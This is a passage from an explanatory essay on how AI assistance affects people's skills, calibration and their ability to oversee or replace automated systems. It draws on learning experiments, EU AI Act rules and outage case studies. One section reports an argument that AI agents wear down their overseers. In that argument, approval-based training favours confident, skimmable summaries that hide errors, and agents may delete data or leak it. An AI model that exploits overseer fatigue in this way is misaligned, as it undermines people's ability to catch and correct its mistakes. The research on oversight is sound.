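| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

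These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the exact scores mean little. But the table suggests that people don't learn much from seeing an error if the AI then fixes it. Those who kept sending their errors to the assistant took the longest and scored the lowest.

The researchers paid everyone a flat fee and asked them to finish as fast as possible. An engineer who expected to maintain the code for the next year might have used the same assistant more carefully.

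Rules against using AI are difficult to enforce in such experiments. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after a stricter warning. For the main study, Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings.

### A chatbot that gives hints

The experiments on fractions and programming let people choose what kind of help they got. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues varied the kind of help in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in a journal in 2025). Their trial covered nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school and, according to PsyPost, took up four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a version that gave teacher-designed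 hints but not solutions, and a control group had no AI.

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group on the practice problems, but 17% worse on the exam that followed without it. Pupils with the guided version did 127% better in practice, and the guidance largely removed the harm in the exam. (The 17% here is a proportion of the control group's score. The engineers' gap of 17 percentage points was larger, about a quarter of their control group's score.)

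This is better evidence about kinds of help than the engineers' table, because the pupils didn't choose their version. The guided version both gave teachers' hints and withheld answers, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. The guided pupils scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice but about the same in the exam, so their practice scores were a poor guide to their exam results. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found the same problem with logic puzzles, where people's performance with AI overstated how well they did alone afterwards.

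### Null and positive results

Some trials have found that AI helps people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes a trial in which 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI, and about 70% of these did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3%. A week later they were ahead by 3.9 points, though that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

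Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. Students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain by nearly half. A week later, nobody broke the rules, and the students who had previously had AI access wrote somewhat better essays unaided (p = 0.083).

The students had good reason to learn, because they knew a test would follow and each correct answer improved their chance of winning $100. They also had a fixed amount of time, so those who saved time on writing could spend it reading, and on average they did. By contrast, the people doing fractions gained nothing from correct answers, and the engineers were trying to finish quickly. The studies differ in many other ways, but these incentives may partly explain why their results disagree.

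Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of these experiments tested specially designed tutors, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary chatbots, but it does show that the well-known negative results are not typical of all AI help.

Other studies found no clear effect in either direction. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what the writers learned. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), people played the end of a game of Othello, in which players capture each other's discs on a 64-square board. The 111 people with an AI coach finished with an average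 of about 27 discs, and the 100 without one with about 22. In two later games without the coach, the difference was a quarter of a disc (−0.58 to 1.09).

There is little evidence about experienced professionals. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 experiment by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may be better at telling which parts of a draft are worth learning from. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) tested adults on a business problem and then asked them to explain its cause without AI. According to Contractor and Reyes, those with less education kept some of the improvement.

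### Answers, attempts and mistakes

In most of these studies, people who asked for explanations or hints did better alone than people who asked for answers. Othello players who more often told the coach what they were thinking did better in the later games, after the coach was withdrawn (a correlation of 0.36). Those who more often asked it for a move did better while they had the coach but worse afterwards (−0.22). Players who explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages outscored the group without AI by 1.8 discs a game. They had not started out measurably better, but Li, Bianchi and colleagues point out that they may have been more inclined to study the board.

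The coach's response also depended on what the player asked. It was more likely to describe the position on the board when asked "was that a bad move?", and it usually named a move when asked what to do next. Li, Bianchi and colleagues confirmed this by rewriting real messages and sending them to four AI models. Players who propose a move or ask about their last one therefore get feedback on their own judgement that they would miss by asking only for the answer.

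Random assignment provides firmer evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some learners towards using the same AI as a tutor, for example with a chatbot that withheld answers or a requirement to take notes. In four of them, including the Turkish trial, the steered learners did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, learners with a guided tutor learned no more than those with ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice reduced how often learners pasted questions into the chatbot but didn't raise their exam scores.

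It is less clear that people must attempt an answer before they see the AI's. The two engineers with the highest quiz scores let the assistant write the code first and worked to understand it afterwards. In the Othello study everyone made the first move alone, which might help to explain why the AI did no harm, but the study had no group that skipped this step. An early attempt does give people a mistake of their own to examine. In the fraction experiments, everyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution, but people who copied the assistant's answers rarely made an error they could learn from.

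### Months and years of use

The longest records come from studies without random assignment. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of records on 26,811 secondary-school students in one Chinese county. It compared how students' results changed after they started using AI with the results of students who never used it. Within six months, AI users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20%. Their entrance exam scores also fell, and the drop took about two years to reach its full size.

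About 81% of the AI users finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that the AI was doing it for them. These students accounted for most of the loss in exam performance. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI did about as well as those students in exams.

The size of the estimate is a reason for caution. A fall of 1.4 standard deviations in average exam scores would take a student from the middle of the class to about the eighth percentile. A teenager who loses interest in school may start using AI and stop studying at the same time, and the comparison would attribute the effects of both to the AI. That the loss grows over time still matters, because a short experiment would miss it. Strömberg and colleagues also found that the loss after five months of use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, possibly because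 students or teachers were adapting.

The evidence on adults is thinner but suggests a similar pattern. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study lasting several weeks in which people were more accurate with AI, but their accuracy without it did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new items just after using the AI declined from week to week.

Strong learners with a reason to keep their skills may avoid the harm. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use in practice records were associated with slower improvement, except among users who had qualified for major contests. Those contests may select people who were already using AI to support their practice, so qualifying itself may not have protected them.

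### Confidence without the AI

Few experiments that withdraw AI help have asked people for probabilities, as Hegeman and colleagues did with images of white blood cells. Several asked people how much they had learned or how well they had done, and the results were mixed.

The engineers who used AI reported learning less than the control group did, and they were right. The American undergraduates with access to AI scored higher on the first test than those without it, but did not rate their knowledge any higher. A week later, both groups guessed that they had answered about 37% or 38% of the questions correctly, when the average was 51%. Students who hadn't had access thought AI would have raised their score by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured effect. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed three points, which was close to the measured effect.

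After the games without the AI coach, the Othello players who had used it rated their own success higher than the control group did (2.95 compared with 2.51), although they had played no better. They may have been carrying over a good impression from the assisted game. The ratings show greater confidence, but they don't measure calibration.

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and measured their confidence as a percentage. Each person judged 40 profiles alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged about 80%. People's confidence moved towards that figure and stayed closer to it after the AI was withdrawn, but their accuracy stayed at about 64%. Hegeman and colleagues note that the shift made calibration worse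 for the majority, who were overconfident to begin with.

All 270 people worked with the AI, so some of the change could have come from doing the task for longer. But half of them learned after each judgement whether they had been right, and their confidence moved less. By the last 40 profiles, it was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Seeing outcomes seems to have made people in this experiment less likely to copy the AI's confidence, though it may do little to reduce overconfidence.

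## Does human oversight depend on unaided judgement?

Many plans for human oversight rely on people to judge when an AI is wrong. People may become worse at this if their confidence moves towards the AI's, as it did in the income-prediction experiment.

To correct a machine's decision, an overseer has to notice that it may be wrong, judge whose answer is right, and act before the decision does harm. If a program approves an insurance claim, for example, the assessor watching it must see something odd about the claim, decide that her suspicion outweighs the approval, and stop the payment. Bainbridge thought it impossible for a person to check a computer's decisions properly. Even an assessor who spots the problem may lack the time or authority to act. Of these three steps, judging whose answer is right depends most directly on unaided skill, and simple arithmetic shows how hard it is.

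### When to override a better machine

Suppose each claim is either genuine or not, and the assessor is right 70% of the time and the program 95%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong on the claims that the program gets wrong. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. In 1,000 claims, she is right and the program is wrong on 35 (0.7 × 0.05 × 1,000), while the program is right and she is wrong on 285 (0.95 × 0.3 × 1,000). She is therefore right in 35 of their 320 disagreements, or about 11%.

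If p is the person's accuracy and q the machine's, the share of disagreements in which the person is right is:

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

| Person's accuracy | Machine's accuracy | Disagreements in 1,000 cases | Person right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 140 | 45 | 32% |
| 70% | 95% | 320 | 35 | 11% |
| 60% | 95% | 410 | 30 | 7% |
| 50% (guessing) | 95% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 70% | 99% | 304 | 7 | 2% |

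An assessor who overrode the program at every disagreement would replace its decisions with her own and make 300 errors instead of 50. She should override it only when she is more likely than the program to be right about that particular claim. If the program is right 95% of the time, she needs to know that she is more than 95% likely to be right.

Two assessors with the same overall accuracy of 70% can therefore have opposite effects on the number of errors, even if each overrides the program only when she is sure. One is sure in 100 of the 1,000 claims and is right in 99 of them. She corrects about five of the program's errors and adds one, which reduces the total from 50 to 46. The other feels equally sure in 300 claims but is right in 85% of them. She corrects about 13 errors and adds 43, which raises the total to 80.

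If the second assessor learned that she is right only 85% of the time when she feels certain, she would stop overriding the program and so stop making its decisions worse. She still wouldn't make them better, because there is no group of claims that she judges more accurately than the program does. Calibration helps an overseer recognise when to leave the program's decisions alone, but to improve on them she also needs enough resolution to pick out some cases that she can judge almost perfectly. She may have it because she has information the program lacks, for example that the claimant's street flooded last week.

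If the program improves to 99% accuracy, the first assessor's best judgements are only as good as the program's, so her overrides no longer help. The second assessor's overrides raise the number of errors from 10 to 52, an increase of 420% compared with 60% before, so poor calibration does proportionally more damage when the program is more accurate.

On the other hand, good calibration helps less when there are fewer errors left to catch. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a related problem. In its model, showing users how reliable an AI is on each task helps them avoid using it for tasks it does badly, but this information is less useful when the AI is more reliable overall.

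If people and machines find the same cases hard, assuming that their errors are independent overstates how often people are right when the two disagree. If the assessor were right on only 25 of the 50 claims the program got wrong, and still right on 70% of all claims, she would be right in about 8% of disagreements.

Her disagreement can still be useful as a reason to look again. Suppose an investigator can establish the right decision on any claim. Investigating the 320 claims on which she and the program disagree would uncover 35 of the program's 50 errors, while investigating 320 claims at random would uncover about 16. If her accuracy fell to 60%, the insurer would have to investigate 410 claims to find 30 errors, which raises the number of investigations per error found from about 9 to 14. At 50% accuracy, using her disagreements to choose claims would be no better than choosing at random.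 She doesn't need to know when she is right for this to work, but she does have to reach her own answer before she sees the program's.

### Does better calibration lead to better reliance?

According to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, deciding whether to defer to a model or override it is itself a judgement about probabilities. If so, training people's calibration should help them use AI advice. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested this in three online studies, using the same income-prediction task as Li and colleagues.

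In the first study, 94 people judged 20 profiles, saw an AI's answer to each and then made a final decision. People whose confidence was a poorer match for their accuracy were more likely to end up wrong, both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Showing people the AI's confidence made them rely on the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve their accuracy.

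The second study compared ways of improving calibration in 241 people working without AI. Some had to think of reasons their answer might be wrong before they said how sure they were. Others bet on their answers with imaginary coins that were later converted into a small bonus. A third group had a practice session in which they learned after each answer whether it was right and whether they had been too sure or not sure enough, and then saw a chart of their results. Thinking of reasons and having the practice session improved calibration, but betting did not. People who received no help were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the two successful groups did.

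In the third study, 57 people had the practice session and 60 did not, before both groups worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. The trained group made better final decisions and was less likely to end up wrong when the AI was right. It was no better at resisting the AI's wrong answers. When people and the AI disagreed, trained people more often went with whichever was more confident. This helped when the AI's confidence reflected whether it was right, but trained people made more errors than untrained people when the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right.

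The training may have helped mainly by making people better at the task, which weakens the support for calibration training. The practice session also taught people about incomes, and the trained group was more accurate even before it saw the AI's advice, averaging 78%. The groups' final accuracy did not clearly differ on cases where people initially disagreed with the AI, which are the cases that matter for overriding it.

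Another experiment compared how much different people gain from AI help. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. Each person judged 160 photographs, and 493 people saw an AI's probability estimate for half of them. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and participants knew that it was more accurate than the average person.

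AI help raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained another 1.4 points. Underconfident people did worse when the AI was wrong, perhaps because they accepted its answers too easily. Overconfident people did worse when it was right, perhaps because they kept to their own answers too often. Even with the overall gain, 68% of the people with AI help did worse than if they had always copied its answer.

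Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern in professionals, using data on 227 radiologists who had read chest X-rays with and without AI. Their accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better improved by half a percentage point more with AI, about as much as the average improvement. But when Martin measured calibration in narrower bands of confidence, the association was weaker and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.24).

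Neither study changed anyone's calibration, so well-calibrated people may have gained more for another reason, such as paying closer attention. The studies still suggest that the people who gain most are often wrong and know it. These people use AI well mostly by deferring to it, which is different from catching its mistakes.

### When the overseer's confidence is borrowed

Li and colleagues detected no difference in the drift in confidence between people who decided with the AI's advice and people who only watched it decide. The watchers gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could not change the outcome. Supervising a machine may therefore be enough to make a person's confidence resemble the machine's.

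The drift also made people's confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy. Before people saw the AI, the more accurate among them tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). The correlation was close to zero while they worked with the AI and afterwards. When the AI acted as an adviser, people with worse calibration rejected more of its correct advice. Most had started out less confident than the AI, and as their confidence rose towards its level, they may have become more willing to stick with their own mistakes.

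The harm was larger in a version of the task where the computer automatically adopted the answer of whichever party was more confident. There, calibration error correlated at −0.43 with the accuracy of the final decisions. This rule matches the rule for overriding given above, but it fails if the person's confidence no longer reflects what they know.

People may also misjudge the work they do with AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help improved people's scores by about three points, but they overestimated their performance by about four.

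Overseers need a reasonably accurate idea of the machine's ability as well as their own. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who misjudge an AI that succeeds 65% of the time. Workers who think it succeeds 70% of the time may rely on it too much, while those who think the rate is 60% do more by hand and can miss some of the AI's benefit.

### Teams of people and machines

In older experiments, a person and a machine together mostly did no better than the better of the two alone. They should have done better if people could reliably tell when to override the machine. Margondai and colleagues summarise a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 106 of these experiments. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Working together improved on the person's results by 0.46 where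 the person was better than the AI, but worsened the AI's results by 0.54 where the AI was better.

That fits the override calculation, but most of the experiments used simple classification programs that predate today's language models, and their results varied enormously. A 2024 trial with a stronger model found the same pattern. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The pattern also appeared in Caplin and colleagues' study, where most participants would have done better by copying the AI.

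Other studies that Margondai and colleagues cite suggest that unaided skill offers some protection when the machine is wrong. In a 2023 experiment, radiologists' accuracy on breast X-rays fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when what they took to be an AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less than others', but it still fell a lot. Skill helps only if the overseer still examines the case, however. In a 2022 experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and chose less well than recruiters whose AI was deliberately worse.

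### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Article 14 covers how companies design these systems. According to the European Commission's online copy, *Article 14*, a system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

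Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

These rules cover noticing, judging and acting, but they set no standard for how well overseers do them. An assessor could understand a program's limits, know about automation bias and have full authority to overrule the program, yet be right in only 7% of her disagreements with it. Neither article expressly requires overseers to keep doing the task themselves or to be tested on it without the program. A regulator could argue that "necessary competence" includes current skill at the task, but a bank could equally argue that a training course three years ago made its staff competent.

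The duties don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them. For stand-alone systems, such as a program that assesses borrowers or job applicants, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European association.

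There are exceptions. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the AI Act will no longer apply directly to machinery, for which the Commission can write separate rules. The Commission can also limit the Act where a sector's own law already contains similar requirements.

Margondai and colleagues describe a 2022 review by Ben Green of 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight such policies require, and that the policies can make a flawed system look acceptable. Margondai and colleagues would instead have regulators set standards for results, such as the share of errors that overseers must catch, and require proof that overseers have stayed competent, as in aviation.

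### Oversight without reviewing each case

Green's conclusion can also support the opposite policy. If people are poor at checking decisions one by one, an organisation could stop asking them to and supervise the machine in other ways. The supervisors may not need to be good at making those decisions themselves.

Audits and statistics can reveal faults that no individual would notice. Suppose an employer checks 20 of a program's decisions each day against known correct answers, and investigates if three or more are wrong. If the program's normal error rate is 2%, this check would raise a false alarm on about 0.7% of days, or two or three times a year. If a fault raised the error rate to 30%, the check would catch it on the first day about 96% of the time. A rise from 2% to 3% would show clearly only after about 1,200 checked decisions, or two months at this pace, but a person reviewing cases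 would probably never notice it. Pooled records also revealed the fall in detection rates among the Polish endoscopists.

Organisations can test the reviewers too. Margondai and colleagues suggest planting known errors among a machine's decisions and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 10 out of 100, their approval is little evidence that a decision is correct, and the organisation can put its effort elsewhere.

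Machines can do some of the checking. A simple program can confirm, without any judgement, that an invoice adds up or that a payment stays within a limit. For harder questions, researchers have had two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a less capable judge. In one experiment that Margondai and colleagues cite, this raised judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% when the debaters had information the judges lacked. In other settings the gains were smaller or disappeared. Researchers have also trained strong models on weaker models' answers to test the effect of imperfect supervision. This recovered much of the strong models' ability, but not all of it.

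These methods work best when there are many similar decisions and the right answer becomes clear soon afterwards. They are much weaker when outcomes are hidden, as when a bank refuses a loan and can't see whether the applicant would have repaid it. Statistics also reveal a fault only after it has affected some cases, which may be tolerable for small refunds but not for an operation on the wrong patient.

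### The argument that oversight wears people down

AI agents are a difficult case for these methods because they carry out varied tasks in many steps, and a single step, such as deleting files or sending private data somewhere, can do lasting damage before anyone sees a result. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that tests before release can't cover every sequence of actions an agent might take, and that checking only the finished product misses errors made along the way. They conclude that a person has to supervise the agent while it works, and that current agents make people worse at this.

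Mitchell and colleagues sum up the problem with supervising agents as "oversight degrades the overseer". The supervisor is usually also the person who wants the task done. The agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. After dozens of harmless requests, people approve the next one without much thought. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over time, people who no longer do the work themselves also lose the knowledge they would need to question it.

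They add that this decline could also affect the agents. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems partly on how users respond to them. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, and developers count each approval as a success, training will favour summaries with those qualities, even if nobody intends it. The next users will then find errors even harder to spot.

Critics could reply that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives its user a page to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan that the user has to keep in mind. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, since people seldom read them closely and may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with an explanation.

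Mitchell and colleagues argue a position and report no new experiment. Their case that people stop paying attention is stronger than their case that people lose skill. The evidence for lost skill comes partly from people's own accounts and from a study of brain activity in 54 essay writers. Margondai and colleagues report that the study's analysis has drawn published criticism. The two problems need different remedies, since a break may be enough for a reviewer who approves too quickly late in the day but will not help one who never learned to write the code she is reviewing. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't measure it.

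Several of their own proposals also support relying less on individual judgement. They recommend planted errors, automatic checks, audits and strict limits on what an agent may do without permission, and point out that many of these measures keep working even when the overseer's judgement has declined. For example, if a company blocks an agent from deleting its database, no employee has to recognise that the agent's reason for deleting it is a bad one.

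An audit still needs correct answers. Sometimes these come from later events or tests, as when a borrower repays or a laboratory examines a growth, but often only experts can supply them. In Martin's study of radiologists, the "correct" reading of each X-ray came from the average judgement of five specialists, so even measuring whether AI helped depended on people who could read an X-ray themselves. A hospital that audits 20 images a day needs far fewer such people than one that has a doctor check every image, but it still needs some. If those specialists came to rely on the same AI, the audit would increasingly compare the AI's readings with judgements the AI had influenced.

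## Taking over when the automation fails

A reviewer who doubts a machine's decision can often set the case aside and ask for a second opinion. When the machine stops, either people do its work or the work stops too. How much their unaided skill can help depends on how long they have before someone gets hurt.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

Hardly anyone can work out what has gone wrong and choose a response within seconds, so the machine has to handle the problem itself or shut down safely. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping (No. 157) follows this principle. A car steering itself along a motorway must brake or swerve without the driver's help to avoid an imminent collision. When it reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over, and if the driver doesn't respond, it stops.

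People with only minutes to act can respond, but mostly by doing what they have practised until it needs little thought. Britain's nuclear regulator is more cautious. It says in its safety principles that protection against fast-developing faults should start automatically and need no human action for about the first 30 minutes.

If a service is out for hours or days, people have time to think, look things up and phone colleagues. They also need enough trained staff to run the service by hand.

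Some systems can gain time by moving to a safe state. If a radar fails, for example, aircraft on the ground can stay there for hours while it is repaired, but aircraft already in the air can't wait that long.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French air accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) found that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust switched off, and the flight controls changed to a mode that no longer prevented a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

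The captain had left for a rest about eight minutes earlier, and two copilots were in the cockpit.

| Time after the autopilot switched off | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The copilot at the controls took over and began to raise the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot said they had lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display became correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously, and the copilot at the controls applied full thrust and kept raising the nose |
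| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned, and the warning stopped as the aircraft fell at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings ended |

The copilots knew almost at once that they had lost their airspeed readings. But they didn't connect this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots switch off the automatic guidance and set a standard nose angle and thrust. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither of them mentioned it.

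Both copilots had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator within the previous six months, so they were not simply out of practice with the procedure. But the exercise followed a scenario they knew, and neither had practised the procedure, or flying by hand at all, at high altitude. Their last stall training had been years earlier, at around 10,000 feet, and they had known in advance that the warning would come. An aircraft at cruising height flies much closer to a stall, and raising the nose soon slows it down.

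A well-learned response may have made things worse. The BEA thought the copilot at the controls might have remembered a nose angle of 12.5 degrees from the take-off stall procedure. Full thrust with the nose up can work near the ground, but the engines have far less power to spare at 37,000 feet.

The aircraft also gave the crew poor information. It displayed no message that the computers had detected conflicting airspeeds. Guidance bars on the main display disappeared and came back several times, sometimes directing the pilot to climb. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings it relied on. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action appeared to set off the alarm.

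Other crews had coped with similar failures. The BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which an Airbus A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. All 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits, though the stall warning sounded in nine of them and the BEA found no sign that any crew had carried out the official procedure. Most of these pilots kept the aircraft level or descended a little. In a simulation of the Air France flight with no pilot input, the aircraft gradually rolled to one side, but its height and nose angle changed little. The copilots mainly needed to make small corrections to keep the wings level and otherwise leave the controls alone.

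Automation had removed nearly all opportunities to fly by hand at high altitude, and the BEA concluded that training had not filled the gap. This supports the concern about lost practice, but it doesn't show that the copilots had lost a skill, since they may never have had this one. The investigators recommended regular practice at handling stalls at high altitude, exercises that surprise the crew, and changes to the displays. The pilot skill studies are consistent with these findings, because experienced pilots had more trouble diagnosing failures than controlling the aircraft.

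### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

In Ukraine in December 2015, staff had hours to respond and did much better. At about 3:35 p.m. on 23 December, attackers who had broken into a regional electricity company's computers began disconnecting its substations. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that 30 substations were off for about three hours. According to later statements, the attack also affected other parts of the grid, and CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* reports that nearly 225,000 customers lost power in total.

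The attackers had also tried to prevent a quick recovery. They damaged the software in equipment that linked the control rooms to the substations, and malware wiped files on the companies' computers. Repairing all this would have taken far longer than three hours. Instead, the companies switched to manual operation, and staff went to the substations and restored the supply.

They could do this because the substations still had manual controls, and enough people who knew how to use them could get there. In SecurityWeek's *Role of Malware in Ukrainian Power Outages Analyzed*, the security specialist Robert M. Lee praised the operators for being able to switch to manual control. Lee expected a similar attack to do less damage in the United States or western Europe, but suggested that operators there could find recovery harder if the power went out. This is one expert's opinion, and nobody has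 compared how quickly the two groups can restore a grid by hand.

Power came back that evening, but restoring the computers took much longer. In February 2016, US government investigators reported that the companies were still operating under restrictions. Manual operation requires people at sites that are normally unstaffed, so a company has to keep finding staff for them long after power is restored.

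### A month without computers at hospitals in San Diego

Researchers have measured the effects of some hospital outages more closely. In May 2021 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment, disrupted a group of four hospitals in San Diego for about four weeks. Staff used paper instead, and many ambulances took their patients elsewhere. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two nearby emergency departments whose own computers were working normally.

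| At the two neighbouring departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals by ambulance | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 |
| Median wait | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Alerts for a suspected stroke | 59 | 102 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |

The extra stroke patients are the most worrying, because delays in treating a stroke can cause permanent disability. The study had no comparison city, and patient numbers were already changing as the pandemic eased, but ordinary variation is unlikely to explain such a large change in a single month.

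These figures don't measure how patients fared in the hospitals under attack. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay tried to measure this across many US attacks in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023). They looked at Medicare patients who were already in a hospital when an attack began, so that changes in who came to hospital wouldn't skew the result, and estimated that these patients' risk of dying there rose by roughly a third.

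Lost skill doesn't explain all of that. A doctor may remember how to prescribe on paper but not know what the patient is allergic to, because the record is on a locked computer. Laboratories can analyse blood as well as ever but have to send the results by hand. Organisation matters too. Larsen and colleagues (2018) examined 76 safety reports from hospital computer outages and found that in nearly half, staff had not followed the backup procedure or had none to follow. Hospitals can fix some of this with printed summaries and prepared forms, without any medical retraining.

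### The outages of November 2026

A string of technology failures in November 2026 tested several fallback procedures. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) lists problems at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration. The US government and the companies found no evidence that these outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

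On 13 November the FAA stopped takeoffs across the country for more than four hours, the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years. A contractor had installed a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (Funk and Freking, 2026) reports that the network then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. These overwhelmed older routers and interrupted radio and radar at 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres.

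In Associated Press' *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights* (2026), the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, says aircraft already in the air landed using "well-known procedures". Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, told the BBC during the outage that "there's no playbook for this", in an interview quoted in Gruenberg's *NATCA president outlines cause of disastrous airline ground stop* (2026). The two men were talking about different problems. Controllers knew how to space out the aircraft in the air and keep the rest on the ground, but they had no ready answer to a fault that was spreading through a network nobody yet understood. Stopping take-offs was expensive, but it gave technicians hours to find the cause.

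Afterwards the FAA switched off the new routers and relied on the ones it had used for 25 years. It could do so because it had hardly begun to replace them. *FAA router rollout paused as senators press for safety testing* (Silverman, 2026) cites a letter from 13 senators saying that the plan covered 3,648 routers, of which about 400 were installed and only 69 were operating. If the fault had appeared after the old routers were gone, the agency would have had much less to fall back on. The senators wanted the FAA to prove, before it resumed the work, that it could switch to a backup and undo an installation. The new routers had passed their tests, which evidently had not included this failure.

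### Why emergency capacity is collective

One skilled person can land an aircraft, but it takes many to restore a grid or run a hospital with paper records. The number needed depends on how many sites fail at once, and an organisation can't tell from ordinary faults whether it has enough people.

Suppose a power company has 20 people who can restore a substation by hand. They work in pairs, and each substation takes an hour, including travel. The company has stopped training newcomers, and one of the 20 retires each year.

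| Years after training stops | Pairs available | Time to restore one substation | Time to restore 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 10 | 5 | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| 12 | 4 | 1 hour | 8 hours |
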